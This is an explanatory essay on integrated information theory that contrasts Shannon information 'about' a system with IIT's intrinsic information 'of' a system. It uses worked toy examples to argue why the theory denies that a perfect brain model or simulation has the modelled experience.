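# Information about a system and information of a system: why integrated information theory denies that a perfect model has the experience it models

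## What integrated information theory says, and the question of a perfect model

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. It offers a procedure for working out, from a system's physical make-up, whether the system is conscious, to what degree, and what its experience is like. Suppose a machine ran a perfect model of your brain, from which an observer could read off every state your brain enters and every response it would give. According to IIT, whether your experience would occur in the machine depends on the machine's own physical causes and effects, however good the model is, and an ordinary digital computer would not have your experience.

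You are having an experience, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be you at that moment. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), the standard statement of the theory, gives the examples of seeing a blue sky and hearing the ocean. Having experiences is separate from being clever or responsive. A dreamer has them while lying still and dealing with nothing in the world. Intelligence, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the word in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, refers to what a system can do, and a perfect model of a brain could presumably do whatever the brain does.

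Many people think a perfect model of your brain would have your experience. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) defines computational functionalism as the thesis that performing computations of the right kind is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. A computation is a pattern of steps that leads from inputs and internal states to new states and outputs, and physically very different devices can carry out the same one. Only sufficiency matters for the perfect model. If the brain's computation is sufficient for your experience, and the machine performs that computation, then the machine has that experience too. A functionalist can still ask whether a given model performs the brain's computation or gets the same results another way, but functionalists usually accept that a detailed simulation of the brain's physics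 performs it. The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, which criticizes the view, describes a claim about this kind of simulation as typical of computational functionalists.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe computational functionalism as popular among computer scientists but not universally accepted. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description on which consciousness depends in each theory. IIT belongs at the level of a system's intrinsic causal structure, which they place between the level of computation and the level of the whole organism. Two machines can compute the same thing even though their parts physically act on one another in different ways, and on IIT those physical interactions determine what the machines experience.

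### From properties of experience to requirements on matter

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience, whereas theories of consciousness usually start from the brain and try to explain how its activity gives rise to experience. In *Integrated Information Theory*, an overview of the theory, Tononi and Boly (2025) begin with the fact that experience exists, which they number as axiom zero, and then look for properties that every conceivable experience must have. They test each property by trying to imagine an experience without it. If you try to imagine a non-unified experience of a flash and a separate bang, for example, you imagine either a single experience containing both, which is unified, or two experiences, each of them unified. Unity is one of five properties that pass, which IIT calls axioms. Spatial extension, the flow of time, a sense of self and emotion fail, because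 people can conceive of experiences that lack them and sometimes have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

IIT then turns each axiom into a postulate, a requirement on the physical substrate of consciousness (the set of interacting parts that supports an experience). The table paraphrases Albantakis and colleagues' formulations, and the text below explains φ, the measure in the fourth row.

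| Property | Axiom: every experience... | Postulate: its physical substrate... |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is specific, this one and no other | in its current state, selects one particular cause state and effect state |
| Integration | is a single whole | does this as a whole, irreducible to separate parts |
| Exclusion | is definite, containing what it contains and neither less nor more | is one definite set of parts, the one with the highest φ among overlapping sets |
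| Composition | has structure, with distinctions and relations that bind them | contains subsets with causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

Waking up in a bedroom illustrates the middle column. The experience of the wall, the bed and your body is yours, and it is this specific experience rather than any other. Its left half does not occur apart from its right half. It stops at the edge of your visual field and leaves out the wall behind your head. It also has parts that are related to each other, such as a body lying on a bed.

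Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that the step from the axioms to the postulates is an inference to a good explanation rather than a deduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* illustrates the gap with epiphenomenalists, who accept that experiences exist and have causes but deny that they have effects, and so can reject the postulate that whatever exists must have effects.

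The axioms are also less secure than Tononi and Boly claim when they call all five irrefutable. In *Integrated information theory*, a largely sympathetic review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) single out exclusion. They find the assumption reasonable, but don't think introspection makes it obvious that no smaller or larger experience exists alongside yours. That seems right, because even if you can notice that your visual field has an edge, you can't tell from inside that nothing else in your head is having a slightly smaller experience of its own.

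### Units, states and cause-effect power

To apply the postulates, IIT describes a physical system as a set of units, such as neurons, groups of neurons or transistors. At any moment each unit is in one of a few states, which in the simplest examples are just on and off. The system's state is the combination of its units' states.

In integrated information theory, a system's physical nature is its cause-effect power, which is its ability to be affected by something and to affect something. The theory calls this the ability to "take and make a difference". An investigator establishes this power by intervening on the system. She sets it to each possible state, lets it take one step, and records the probability of each next state. The resulting table is the transition probability matrix.

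For example, two on/off units, A and B, might be wired so that at each step each one copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, then one step later A is off and B is on. If A is off and B is on, they swap back. If both are on or both are off, nothing changes. These four results make up the whole matrix, and every probability in it is zero or one because the pair is free of noise. Albantakis and colleagues insist on weighting all the possible states equally, regardless of how often an observer sees each one, so every row counts the same even if the pair, left to itself, would stay in one state forever.

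Now suppose A is on and B is off. B must have been on one step earlier, because A copied it, and B will be on one step later, because it is about to copy A. In IIT's terms, A in its current state *specifies* a cause and an effect. This means only that A's being on makes some past and future states of B more probable than they would be by chance. Specifying in this sense implies no reader and no knowledge.

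### Complexes, φ and Φ

The measure φ (small phi) indicates how far a system's cause-effect power is irreducible to that of its parts. To find it, one cuts the system, replaces the influences across the cut with noise, and checks how much of what the system specified about itself is lost. If two units, A and B, copy each other, replacing A's influence on B with noise means that B's next state no longer depends on A, so the pair has φ above zero. If each unit copies only itself, a cut between them severs nothing, so φ for the pair is zero and the pair is really two things. Larger systems can be cut in many ways, and φ is based on the cut that does the least damage.

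Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), the paper that founded the theory, gives the best-known example. The sensor chip of an idealised one-megapixel camera consists of a million photodiodes, each of which can be on or off. The chip therefore has two to the power of a million possible states, or a million bits of information, and could register every frame of every film ever made. But no photodiode affects any other, so the camera would perform exactly as before if the chip were cut into a million pieces, one for each photodiode. According to IIT, then, having a huge number of distinguishable states is not enough to make the chip one conscious thing.

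Integration alone leaves too many candidates for consciousness, because countless overlapping sets of neurons in a brain have φ above zero. Under IIT's exclusion rule, only the overlapping set with the highest φ is conscious, and IIT calls it a complex. The rule also covers grain, the level of detail at which one describes the units and their states. One can describe the same tissue neuron by neuron or in clusters, and millisecond by millisecond or over longer intervals, but only the description with the highest φ determines what the conscious system is. Tononi and Boly defend the rule with a principle they call maximal existence, according to which, when several candidates share parts, the one that exists is the one that exists the most. On their account, a human body is highly integrated and clearly bounded but probably has lower φ than a complex inside its brain, and so has no experience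 of its own in addition to the person's.

Once we have used φ to identify a complex, we list what every subset of its units specifies within it, under the last postulate. Each irreducible cause and effect that a subset specifies is a distinction. A relation exists where the causes or effects of distinctions overlap on the same units in the same states. In the copying pair, A specifies a cause and an effect that both concern B, and B specifies a cause and an effect that both concern A. This gives two distinctions that don't overlap with each other, though each overlaps with itself because its cause and effect concern the same unit. The two units taken together add no further distinction. The distinctions and relations together make up the cause-effect structure.

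Such structures grow very quickly as units are added. Tononi and Boly give upper bounds of 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations for a complex of four on/off units. Barrett and colleagues point out that the cause-effect structure is also different from the wiring diagram, which shows which components physically act on which others. The wiring helps determine the structure, but the structure is far larger.

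Φ (capital phi) is the sum of the φ values of all these distinctions and relations. It measures how much consciousness a set of units has, whereas the φ of the whole system determines which set is conscious.

### The identity between an experience and a structure

IIT's central claim is the explanatory identity. Albantakis and colleagues state that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a complex in its current state, and that every property of the experience is explained by a property of that structure, with no further ingredients. How the experience feels is how the structure is organised, and Φ is its quantity. They mean that the structure is the experience, described in terms an outside investigator can use, and not a separate thing that corresponds to it as a thermometer reading corresponds to the warmth of a room.

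Barrett and colleagues distinguish a "strong" IIT, on which the identity holds for every physical system, from a "weak" IIT, which is only a search for measurable quantities that help explain changes in consciousness under particular experimental conditions. The best evidence they cite comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response. The response is varied and widespread in conscious people, but local and stereotyped in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. That result fits weak IIT equally well, and arguably some rival theories too. Weak IIT doesn't imply anything about whether computers have experiences, so anyone who denies experience to a perfect model on the basis of IIT needs the strong version. Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has yet computed Φ for any real physical system.

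Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch use this identity in *Consciousness* (2014) to argue that a simulation of a conscious brain has no consciousness, just as a simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. They grant that the physical computer is as real as the brain, but they say that finding out whether it is conscious requires analysing its transistors and the complexes they form, not the simulated neurons. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), describes this position as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, since it denies consciousness to a conventional computer whatever program it runs.

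Two systems are functionally equivalent if they produce the same inputs and outputs, or the same sequences of states, under a fixed mapping from one to the other. They are phenomenally equivalent if their experiences are the same. Computational functionalists hold that functionally equivalent systems are also phenomenally equivalent. IIT denies this, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that two systems can even share all their whole-system transitions and still differ in cause-effect structure. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the preprint of the theory's current version, compares two coin counters that perform the same function with equivalent global dynamics. Each forms a complex of three units with a φ of 2 ibits, the theory's unit of intrinsic information, but their distinctions are completely different, and one has a much lower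 Φ (3.64 ibits) than the other. Findlay and colleagues extend the argument to computers with a calculation for a small stored-program machine that simulates another system.

IIT still allows for conscious machines, and Tononi concluded in a 2004 paper that it should be possible to build them. According to the theory, whether a machine is conscious depends on how its parts act on one another.

### Versions of the theory

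IIT has changed considerably in twenty years. The 2004 version, now called IIT 1.0, was based on two properties of experience, its unity and the vast number of alternatives that each experience rules out. Φ then stood for the information that a system integrates across its weakest link, which is roughly what φ measures today. Complexes could also share elements, which is no longer allowed under exclusion. Version 2.0 followed in 2008 and 3.0 in 2014. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an older list of five axioms that begins with existence. Existence has since become axiom zero, and intrinsicality has become a separate axiom. Version 4.0, from 2023, introduced a new measure of intrinsic information and an explicit account of relations.

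Tononi and Boly's 2025 overview keeps that framework and derives from it a broader metaphysics in which only conscious entities genuinely exist. A reader can take the identity claim seriously without accepting this metaphysics, although the overview uses its principles about existence to justify exclusion. The theory's scientific standing is disputed, and in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues answer critics who call the theory pseudoscience.

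### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic", "of" and "about"

Papers on IIT mostly distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic perspectives, existence and information. The prepositions "of" and "about" express the same contrast more plainly. Extrinsic information is information *about* something, which an observer or user can learn from something else. Intrinsic information is the information *of* a system, meaning what the system in its current state specifies about its own causes and effects.

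The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a photograph of a cue ball. The photograph carries information about the ball for anyone who looks at it, but the photodiodes that recorded it did not act on one another, so the camera has none of this information for itself. The neurons of a brain do act on one another. Like the photograph, a perfect model of that brain carries information about the brain for whoever can read the model. The machine that runs the model also has intrinsic information, since its transistors affect one another, but they specify causes and effects among transistors rather than neurons.

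## Information about a system: what a model, record or message carries

The usual measure of how much an observer can learn about one thing from another comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. The measure applies to a photograph, a brain scan or a perfect model as well as to a telegram.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about something before she looks. If a variable X has several possible values x, each with a probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

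H(X) = Σ p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

where the sum runs over all the values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because the observer can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, explain that entropy is also the smallest number of binary digits per symbol, on average, that an engineer needs to encode the messages from a source.

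Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once the observer knows Y. The mutual information is zero only if X and Y are statistically independent, and it can't exceed H(X).

The two on/off units A and B copy each other, so they swap states at every step. A separate register can log their states at each step in two memory cells, one for A and one for B, without influencing the pair. If the pair's four states are equally likely, its entropy is 4 × ¼ × log₂4, or 2 bits. An observer who reads the register knows the pair's state for certain, so the mutual information between the register and the pair is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, the most that anything could carry about the pair's state. If the cell for B broke and filled with random values, the observer would learn only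 A's state, and the mutual information would fall to 1 bit.

Very different devices could carry the same 2 bits. One is a lookup table, such as a memory chip that stores the successor of each of the four states and steps from entry to entry. Another is a mirrored network, a second pair of units that copy each other. If someone picks a starting state at random and sets the original pair and both devices to it, each device will show the original pair's current state at every later step. The mutual information between the original pair and either device is 2 bits, so one can't tell from that figure how the device works inside.

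A carrier can have information about a system even if neither affects the other. Two registers that log the same pair, for example, carry 2 bits about each other. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi distinguish Shannon's measure, which requires only a correlation and so can apply to two units that merely share an input, from IIT's integrated information, which requires causes and effects.

### What the user supplies

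The figure of 2 bits is correct only if all four states are equally likely. That requires someone to choose the starting state at random, because the pair on its own never visits all four. If an observer knows that one unit started on and the other off, she knows that the pair alternates between two states. At a random moment she therefore faces 1 bit of uncertainty, which the register removes. If she knows that both units started on, she knows they are still on and learns nothing from the register. The device works the same way in all these cases.

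She also needs to know the code. A register that stored 1 for off and 0 for on would still carry 2 bits. There are 24 ways to pair the register's four states one-to-one with the states of A and B, and all of them give the same mutual information. An observer using the wrong code would misread the pair's state even though the register carried full information about it.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi give a subtler example, a noisy channel with four coloured inputs, each of which leads to one of two outputs with equal probability. The channel can pass at most 1 bit per symbol. Its designer can send only red and green, which the receiver never confuses, and label them 0 and 1. Or she can send all four colours and label them with two digits: red 00, yellow 01, green 11 and blue 10. A receiver who sees the output that yellow and green share then knows that the second digit is 1, but nothing about the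 first. Both schemes deliver 1 bit per symbol, but the receiver learns different things in each.

Finally, someone has to choose which variables to measure information about. The register carries 2 bits about the states of A and B, 1 bit about whether A and B match, and presumably none about their temperature. In another of Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's examples, a channel passes 1 bit about which picture its source shows, but only half a bit about whether the picture contains a face. If the designer rearranges which pictures lead to which outputs, the channel can pass a full bit about whether the picture contains a face, even though its capacity hasn't changed.

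Once someone has fixed the variables and the probabilities, these determine the mutual information. The register would stay correlated with the pair even if nobody were left to read it. The user decides which correlation the number describes and what the symbols stand for. The philosopher John Searle makes the stronger claim that all information needs an observer.

### Reading stimuli from neurons

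Neuroscientists use the same measure when they ask what a neuron "codes for". In *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2016), extrinsic information is the mutual information I(X;S) between the states X of some neurons and the external stimuli S.

The amount of information a neuron carries can change with the experiment and the question, even when the neuron behaves the same way. Say an experimenter shows an animal pictures of faces and houses, and one neuron fires at every face and never at a house. If she shows the two equally often, the neuron carries 1 bit about the kind of picture. If nine pictures in ten are faces, it carries 0.47 bits, like the biased coin. If she sorts the same pictures into bright and dark, the neuron may carry no information about which group a picture belongs to.

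Zaeemzadeh and Tononi ask whether a researcher decoding from a brain should use the entire brain, the cortex or some smaller region, and whether she should measure single spikes, average firing rates or the release of calcium at synapses. Information theory can't settle this, since adding more units or finer detail never lowers the mutual information. Successful decoding doesn't settle it either. Researchers can decode sensory, motor, cognitive and even emotional variables from the cerebellum, which has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. Yet according to Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, surgeons can remove the cerebellum completely without much change in what the patient experiences. They compare such decoding to telling the time from a tree's shadow. Being able to do so does not mean that the shadow encodes the time *for the tree*.

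The formula for mutual information can measure intrinsic as well as extrinsic information. Oizumi and colleagues use it for intrinsic information by applying it to a system's own past and present states, with all past states weighted equally. By this measure, which comes from IIT 2.0 and has since been replaced in the theory, the swapping pair has 2 bits of information about itself. This information counts as intrinsic because the variables are all inside the system and the weighting is fixed, so the experimenter doesn't choose the probabilities.

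### Kinds of model, from a description to a duplicate

A model can be perfect in several senses, depending on the kind of model. The table orders seven kinds by how much they share with the target system.

| Kind of model | What it shares with the target system | When it is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | Nothing physical; it consists of statements about the system | The statements are true, and a reader can work out every state and response from them |
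| Recording | The sequence of states that the system actually went through | Every logged state matches the actual state at that moment |
| Lookup table | The pairing of each state and input with what follows | It has an entry for every possible case, and every entry is right |
| Predictive model | The same pairing, which it produces by calculation | It gives the right answer, or the right probabilities, for every case, including cases nobody has observed |
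| Running simulation | The order of states, step by step, under a fixed mapping | From every starting state, its states follow one another as the system's do, with the same probabilities |
| Circuit with the same causal wiring | One physical unit for each unit, with the same influences among them | Its transition probability matrix is the same, unit for unit |
| Physical duplicate | All physical properties, down to the finest grain | It differs from the system only in location and history |

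A user of a perfect model can read off every response that the target system *would* give, whereas a perfect recording contains only the responses it did give. If the swapping pair starts with A on and B off, a log of it shows only alternation, however long it runs, so nobody could tell from the log alone what the pair would have done with both units on. The register is limited in the same way, because it carries all the information about the pair's current state and none about the states the pair never enters.

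Every other kind in the table can carry complete extrinsic information, so the table's order does not rank the models by how informative they are. For example, from the two written sentences "Each unit copies the other's previous state" and "A is now on and B is off", a reader can work out everything else about the pair.

The rows of the table differ in how the answer comes about. A predictive model of the pair can give the state a million steps ahead without working through the steps between, because an even number of swaps restores the original state. A running simulation passes through all million states in order, but it may run on hardware that looks nothing like the pair, with one processor updating simulated A and simulated B in turn. In a circuit with the same causal wiring, such as the mirrored network, A and B are each represented by a separate physical unit, which could be a neuron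 or a relay, and each unit acts directly on the other.

Computational functionalists usually accept that a detailed running simulation would share the experience of the system it simulates. Under IIT, a model can share that experience only if it has the same causal wiring as the system, at the grain that determines the complex.

Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, built two small simulated networks that show how much a recording can leave out. Each has 13 on/off units in three levels. Eight units relay a pattern from a row of eight sensors, four detectors each receive input from five neighbouring relay units, and the top unit turns on when any detector does. The networks differ only in what activates the detectors. In B1, the detectors respond to a segment of two or three adjacent active units with inactive units around it (01110, 01100 or 00110).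 In B2, they respond to an odd number of active units in the centre (01110 or 00100).

Both kinds of detector respond to 01110. When Mayner and colleagues presented a stimulus containing that pattern, the two networks settled into exactly the same state, so a recording of one would have been a perfect recording of the other. But the cause-effect structures came out different, because the detectors would have behaved differently if the input had been different. According to IIT, B1 would experience a segment and B2 a "centred odd" pattern. (Mayner and colleagues assumed that the networks were complexes and did not check this for every state.)

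A functionalist can agree that a recording is not enough, because the computation a device performs also depends on what it would do with other inputs. But nobody has observed a difference in experience between B1 and B2. The difference follows from IIT, and only someone who already accepts the theory's identity claim has a reason to believe that difference exists.

### Messages and meanings

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of information theory. Weaver wrote in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that, in this theory, a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent as regards information. Mayner and colleagues give the example of noise on an untuned television, which is more varied in the information-theoretic sense than the frames of a film but means far less to anyone watching.

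In IIT, meaning belongs to experiences. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi imagine that Alice sees a house on fire, worries about her cat and texts Bob, who then pictures the fire. On their account, the meaning of Alice's experience is the same as how it feels, and both are the cause-effect structure of a complex in her brain. Seeing the house on fire corresponds to a part of that structure. The text message has no meaning of its own. It communicates meaning only if it triggers a similar part of a structure in Bob, so his brain has to be organised somewhat like hers.

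Under IIT, communicating a meaning is much harder than transmitting a symbol. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe a case in which every thought of one person reliably triggers a different thought in another, such as "tang" whenever the first thinks "gnat". The mutual information is as high as it can be, but the thoughts don't match. They also imagine two computer programs that exchange messages without error in what looks like a human conversation. According to IIT, standard computers have at most trivial experience, so the programs would have no meaning to communicate, however well they transmitted symbols.

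Shannon himself said that mutual information leaves out meaning, and this isn't in dispute. The claim that meaning is a cause-effect structure doesn't follow from it. *Consciousness and Content from the Perspective of the Integrated Information Theory* (Negro, 2023) reviews causal theories of content, on which the content of a mental representation is the thing in the world that causes it. Someone who holds such a theory can accept everything Zaeemzadeh and Tononi write about entropy and still think that the programs' messages mean something.

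### Perception as matching

If meaning is entirely internal, IIT has to explain how an experience can relate to the world. Mayner and colleagues answer that a stimulus only triggers a state, and the system's own connections supply the meaning. In what they call the "dreaming" condition, they cut B1 off from its sensors and switched all its units off. They still found 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations, though they calculated only a sample of the full structure.

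To measure how far a stimulus is responsible for the state of some subset of units, they define a triggering coefficient:

t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

Here p is the probability of the subset's state given the stimulus, and q is its average probability over all possible stimuli, equally weighted. The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus guarantees the state and 0 if the stimulus makes no difference. It is also set to 0 if the stimulus makes the state less likely. For the top unit of B1, a stimulus containing a segment gave a numerator of 0.994 bits and a coefficient of 0.83. These values imply that the stimulus raised the unit's chance of being on from about 44% to about 87%.

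They then multiply the φ of each distinction and relation by its triggering coefficient and add up the results to get perceptual richness, the amount of experience that the stimulus triggered. A sequence of stimuli gets a similar score, called perceptual differentiation, which counts a recurring distinction or relation only once. *Matching* is the amount by which an environment's typical sequences outscore random ones. In 32 trials with four stimuli each, B1 matched an environment full of segments better than B2 did, and B2 did better in an environment full of centred odd patterns. Mayner and colleagues had designed the networks to respond to those patterns, so the result shows little more than that the measure works as intended.

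High matching doesn't mean that each experience is accurate. Mayner and colleagues showed B1 the pattern 01110 in three environments. In the first, a process generated segments of three. In the second, two shorter segments happened to overlap, and in the third, the pattern came up by chance in pure noise. B1 entered the same state each time, so according to IIT its experience was the same, although only the first environment contained anything for that experience to represent.

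Mayner and colleagues suggest an extrinsic counterpart to matching for computers, based on the mutual information between a machine's sensors and groups of its internal units, but they don't calculate it for any machine. A computer that dealt with the world as well as a person does could presumably score very high on it, though in their view nothing would mean anything to the computer.

Negro concludes that matching has only a contingent role in IIT. Evolution and learning shape a brain so that its cause-effect structures fit its surroundings, but the structures would have the same content without that history. If a physical duplicate of Alice's brain formed by accident in the same state, it would therefore have her experience of the burning house, with the same meaning, even though it had never encountered a house.

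Negro also considers cases in which a brain seems to represent something unconsciously. In one experiment, people judged whether a face was famous more quickly if the same face had just appeared too briefly for them to report seeing it. The natural description is that some neurons represented the face without any experience of it. Negro replies on IIT's behalf that the neurons' state was about a face only from an outside observer's point of view, perhaps because those neurons lie outside the complex. That reply seems too hasty, because the hidden face sped up the person's own judgement without an experimenter having to decode anything. Other parts of the same brain used the information. So if information about a face is extrinsic whenever it lies outside the complex, a mechanism with no experience or point of view can use extrinsic information, and "extrinsic" can't simply mean "for an observer".

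## Information of a system: how the theory defines and measures it

Intrinsic information measures how strongly a system's present state constrains its own next and previous states. To calculate it, an investigator needs the system's current state and its transition probability matrix, a table of how likely each next state is after she sets the system to a given state. The formula has no term for a stimulus, a message or a second system. IIT 4.0 expresses the result in ibits (intrinsic bits).

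### Effects and causes

Call the current state s and a possible next state e. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* defines the intrinsic information that s specifies about e as

ii(effect) = p(e|s) × log₂( p(e|s) / p(e) )

Here p(e|s) is the probability that the system goes into e after someone sets it to s. The chance level, p(e), is the average of this probability over all the states someone could set the system to, with equal weight on each. The logarithm, which IIT calls informativeness, grows as s raises the probability of e further above chance. The factor in front of it, selectivity, grows as the probability concentrates on e. The effect that the system specifies is the possible next state with the highest product of these two factors.

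The two units A and B copy each other. If A is on and B is off, written (1,0), the next state is certain to be (0,1). Only one of the pair's four states leads to (0,1), so the chance level of (0,1) is ¼. The pair therefore specifies 1 × log₂(1/¼) = 2 ibits about its effect. Every other next state has zero probability and adds nothing.

Selectivity makes no difference in that example, but it does once there is noise. Suppose we add a third unit that turns on or off at random and has no connection to A or B. Two next states are now possible, each with a probability of ½ against a chance level of ⅛, so the three units specify only ½ × log₂4 = 1 ibit. Each further random unit halves the figure again. The mutual information between the system's successive states would stay at 2 bits, because random units don't change how much an observer can predict. IIT applies this penalty because it holds that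 a system has to select one state, and that it does so less definitely when the probability is spread over several.

On the cause side, c stands for a possible previous state:

ii(cause) = p(c|s) × log₂( p(s|c) / p(s) )

The logarithm now measures how much c would raise the probability of the current state, and the factor in front is the probability that c was the previous state, given the current one. The matrix gives only the probabilities of later states given earlier ones, so the investigator calculates p(c|s) with Bayes' rule, starting from the assumption that all previous states are equally likely. Only (0,1) leads to (1,0), so the swapping pair also specifies 2 ibits about its cause.

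Cause information and effect information differ when several states lead to the same one. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) describe four noiseless units, each with its own rule for responding to the others, that specify 4 ibits of cause information and 4 ibits of effect information. When they gave one unit the same rule as another, the effect information fell to 3 ibits and the cause information to 1.5, because two different earlier states could now have produced the present one.

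The cause that a system specifies need not be what actually happened. If an experimenter sets the pair to (1,0), the pair still specifies (0,1) as its cause, even if it was never in (0,1). Intrinsic information about a cause is therefore not a memory, and a register that logs the pair's states would be a much better guide to its history.

### Why the investigator has to intervene

All these probabilities describe what happens when someone sets the system to a state, which can differ from what happens when she finds it there. Both units of a swapping pair stay on if they start on, so someone who only watched them could not tell whether they were copying each other, were stuck, or were both following a hidden third device. But if she turns B off and sees A go off one step later, she knows that B affects A.

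Lombardi and López (2018), in *What Does ‘Information’ Mean in Integrated Information Theory?*, illustrate the same point with two television sets that receive one broadcast. You can learn what either set is showing by looking at the other, but nothing you do to one set changes the picture on the other. Switching off the transmitter changes both.

Intervention also brings in states that the system never enters by itself, and these affect the result. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* compares two versions of a five-unit network, one in which a unit happens to be off and one in which that unit is fixed off. Recordings of the two at that moment would look identical, but the first is a complex of five units with 23 distinctions, and the second is a complex of only four units with 14. They differ because the unit that happens to be off could have come on, and the other units would then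 have behaved differently.

### From intrinsic information to φ

To get from intrinsic information to φ, the investigator replaces the chance level with the probability that remains after a cut:

φ(effect) = p(e|s) × log₂( p(e|s) / p_cut(e|s) )

She does the same on the cause side, with p(s|c) and p_cut(s|c) inside the logarithm, and keeps the smaller of the two values for that cut.

A cut to the swapping pair replaces A's influence on B, B's influence on A, or both with noise. If only the connection from A to B is cut, A will still go off, since it copies B, but B will come on only half the time. The probability of (0,1) drops from 1 to ½, so the loss is log₂2 = 1 ibit. If both connections are cut, the probability drops to ¼ and the loss is 2 ibits. The figures are the same on the cause side.

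To find the cut that does the least damage, which determines φ, IIT divides each cut's loss by the largest loss that cut could cause in any system with the same number of units. Marshall and colleagues prove that this maximum is the number of possible connections the cut severs. The one-way cut scores 1/1 and the two-way cut scores 2/2, so they tie. When cuts tie, version 4.0 uses the one with the larger absolute loss, so the pair's φ is 2 ibits rather than 1.

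A published example gives the same result. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* reports a φ of 1.74 ibits for a ring of six units, each of which copies the one before it with about 98% reliability. A one-way cut through the middle of the ring severs one working connection and loses about 0.87 ibits. A two-way cut severs two working connections and loses about 1.75 ibits. The two cuts tie after the division, and the published value matches the larger loss.

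The division is meant to offset a bias toward cutting off single units. Such cuts usually sever few connections, so without the division IIT would tend to choose them even when the system was most weakly connected between two large halves. Marshall and colleagues tested the rule on four noisy units that formed two strongly connected pairs, with weak links between the pairs. The rule selected the cut between the pairs, and φ was 21% of the intrinsic information. In a more evenly connected network, φ was 48% of it.

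The tie rule is harder to defend. Version 4.0 derives it from maximal existence, the principle behind the exclusion rule, but the paper lists the treatment of ties as one of the choices still open. This choice doubles the answer for the swapping pair.

Neither unit has any φ by itself, because A's next state depends only on B and B's only on A. The pair is therefore a complex. Each of its two distinctions has 1 ibit, and each distinction's overlap with itself adds 1 more. This makes Φ, the sum over the whole cause-effect structure, 4 ibits.

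### Why the register has no φ

The register that logs the pair overwrites its two memory cells at every step. To find the register's intrinsic information, the investigator treats A and B as background and sets the cells to each of their four possible states. The cells' next contents are the same every time because they depend only on A and B. The actual probability therefore equals the chance level, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, and the register has no intrinsic information, although it still carries 2 bits about the pair for anyone who reads it.

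If the register stops logging and each cell keeps its current value, each of the four states leads to itself with certainty. The two cells together then specify 1 × log₂4 = 2 ibits, the same as the swapping pair. But neither cell affects the other, so φ is zero, and under version 4.0 they would be two separate one-unit complexes with 1 ibit each. The register and the pair have the same number of states and differ only in whether their parts affect each other.

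According to IIT, the register is not part of the pair's complex, even while it is logging. Cutting every connection between the pair and the register's cells would destroy something, because the pair affects the cells, but IIT also considers one-way cuts. The register doesn't affect the pair, so cutting only the influences from the register to the pair changes nothing, and the φ of all four units together is zero. Marshall and colleagues explain that IIT needs one-way cuts because a part that can't affect the rest of a system doesn't help to specify the system's state. IIT therefore implies that even a flawless record that is wired to a conscious system and updated at every step is not part of that system.

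### Differences from mutual information

Mutual information is an average over the states that a variable might be in, while IIT's measure concerns the one state that a system is actually in, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose two units each turn on only if both were on one step earlier. From (1,1) the pair goes to (1,1), and from any of the other three states it goes to (0,0). In state (1,1) the pair specifies an effect with a chance level of ¼, which gives 2 ibits. In state (0,0) it specifies an effect with a chance level of ¾, which gives 0.42 ibits. The average effect information over all four starting states is 0.81, which is the mutual information in bits between the pair's successive states. This average correctly describes the device over many trials, but the pair doesn't have 0.81 ibits of effect information in any particular state.

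Mutual information can also relate any two variables someone chooses, such as a neuron and a picture or the register and the pair. In IIT's formulas, s, e and c are all states of the same set of units, and everything outside that set is background. Destroying the register would not change the pair's 2 ibits, but without the pair the register would have nothing to carry information about.

IIT also differs from Shannon's theory in requiring irreducibility, so only information that a cut would destroy counts towards φ. The register's 2 bits about the pair are the sum of 1 bit in each cell, and someone could move the cells to opposite ends of a building without losing either bit. Separating them doesn't lower Shannon's measure, which suits an engineer who cares only that the message arrives.

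### The 2026 revision

Everything so far follows version 4.0. In *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) have since changed the measure, which drastically affects the swapping pair. They begin with a single unit that copies its own state without error. An experimenter can turn it on, then off, and see that it stays as she left it each time. But if nobody interferes with a unit that is on, it can only stay on, so they argue that it can't make a difference to itself.

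They therefore require two things of a system. It must raise the probability of one particular state, which is what the old measure captured and which they now call *intrinsic specification*. It must also leave itself alternatives, which they call *intrinsic differentiation* and measure on the effect side as

differentiation(effect) = −log₂ p(e|s)

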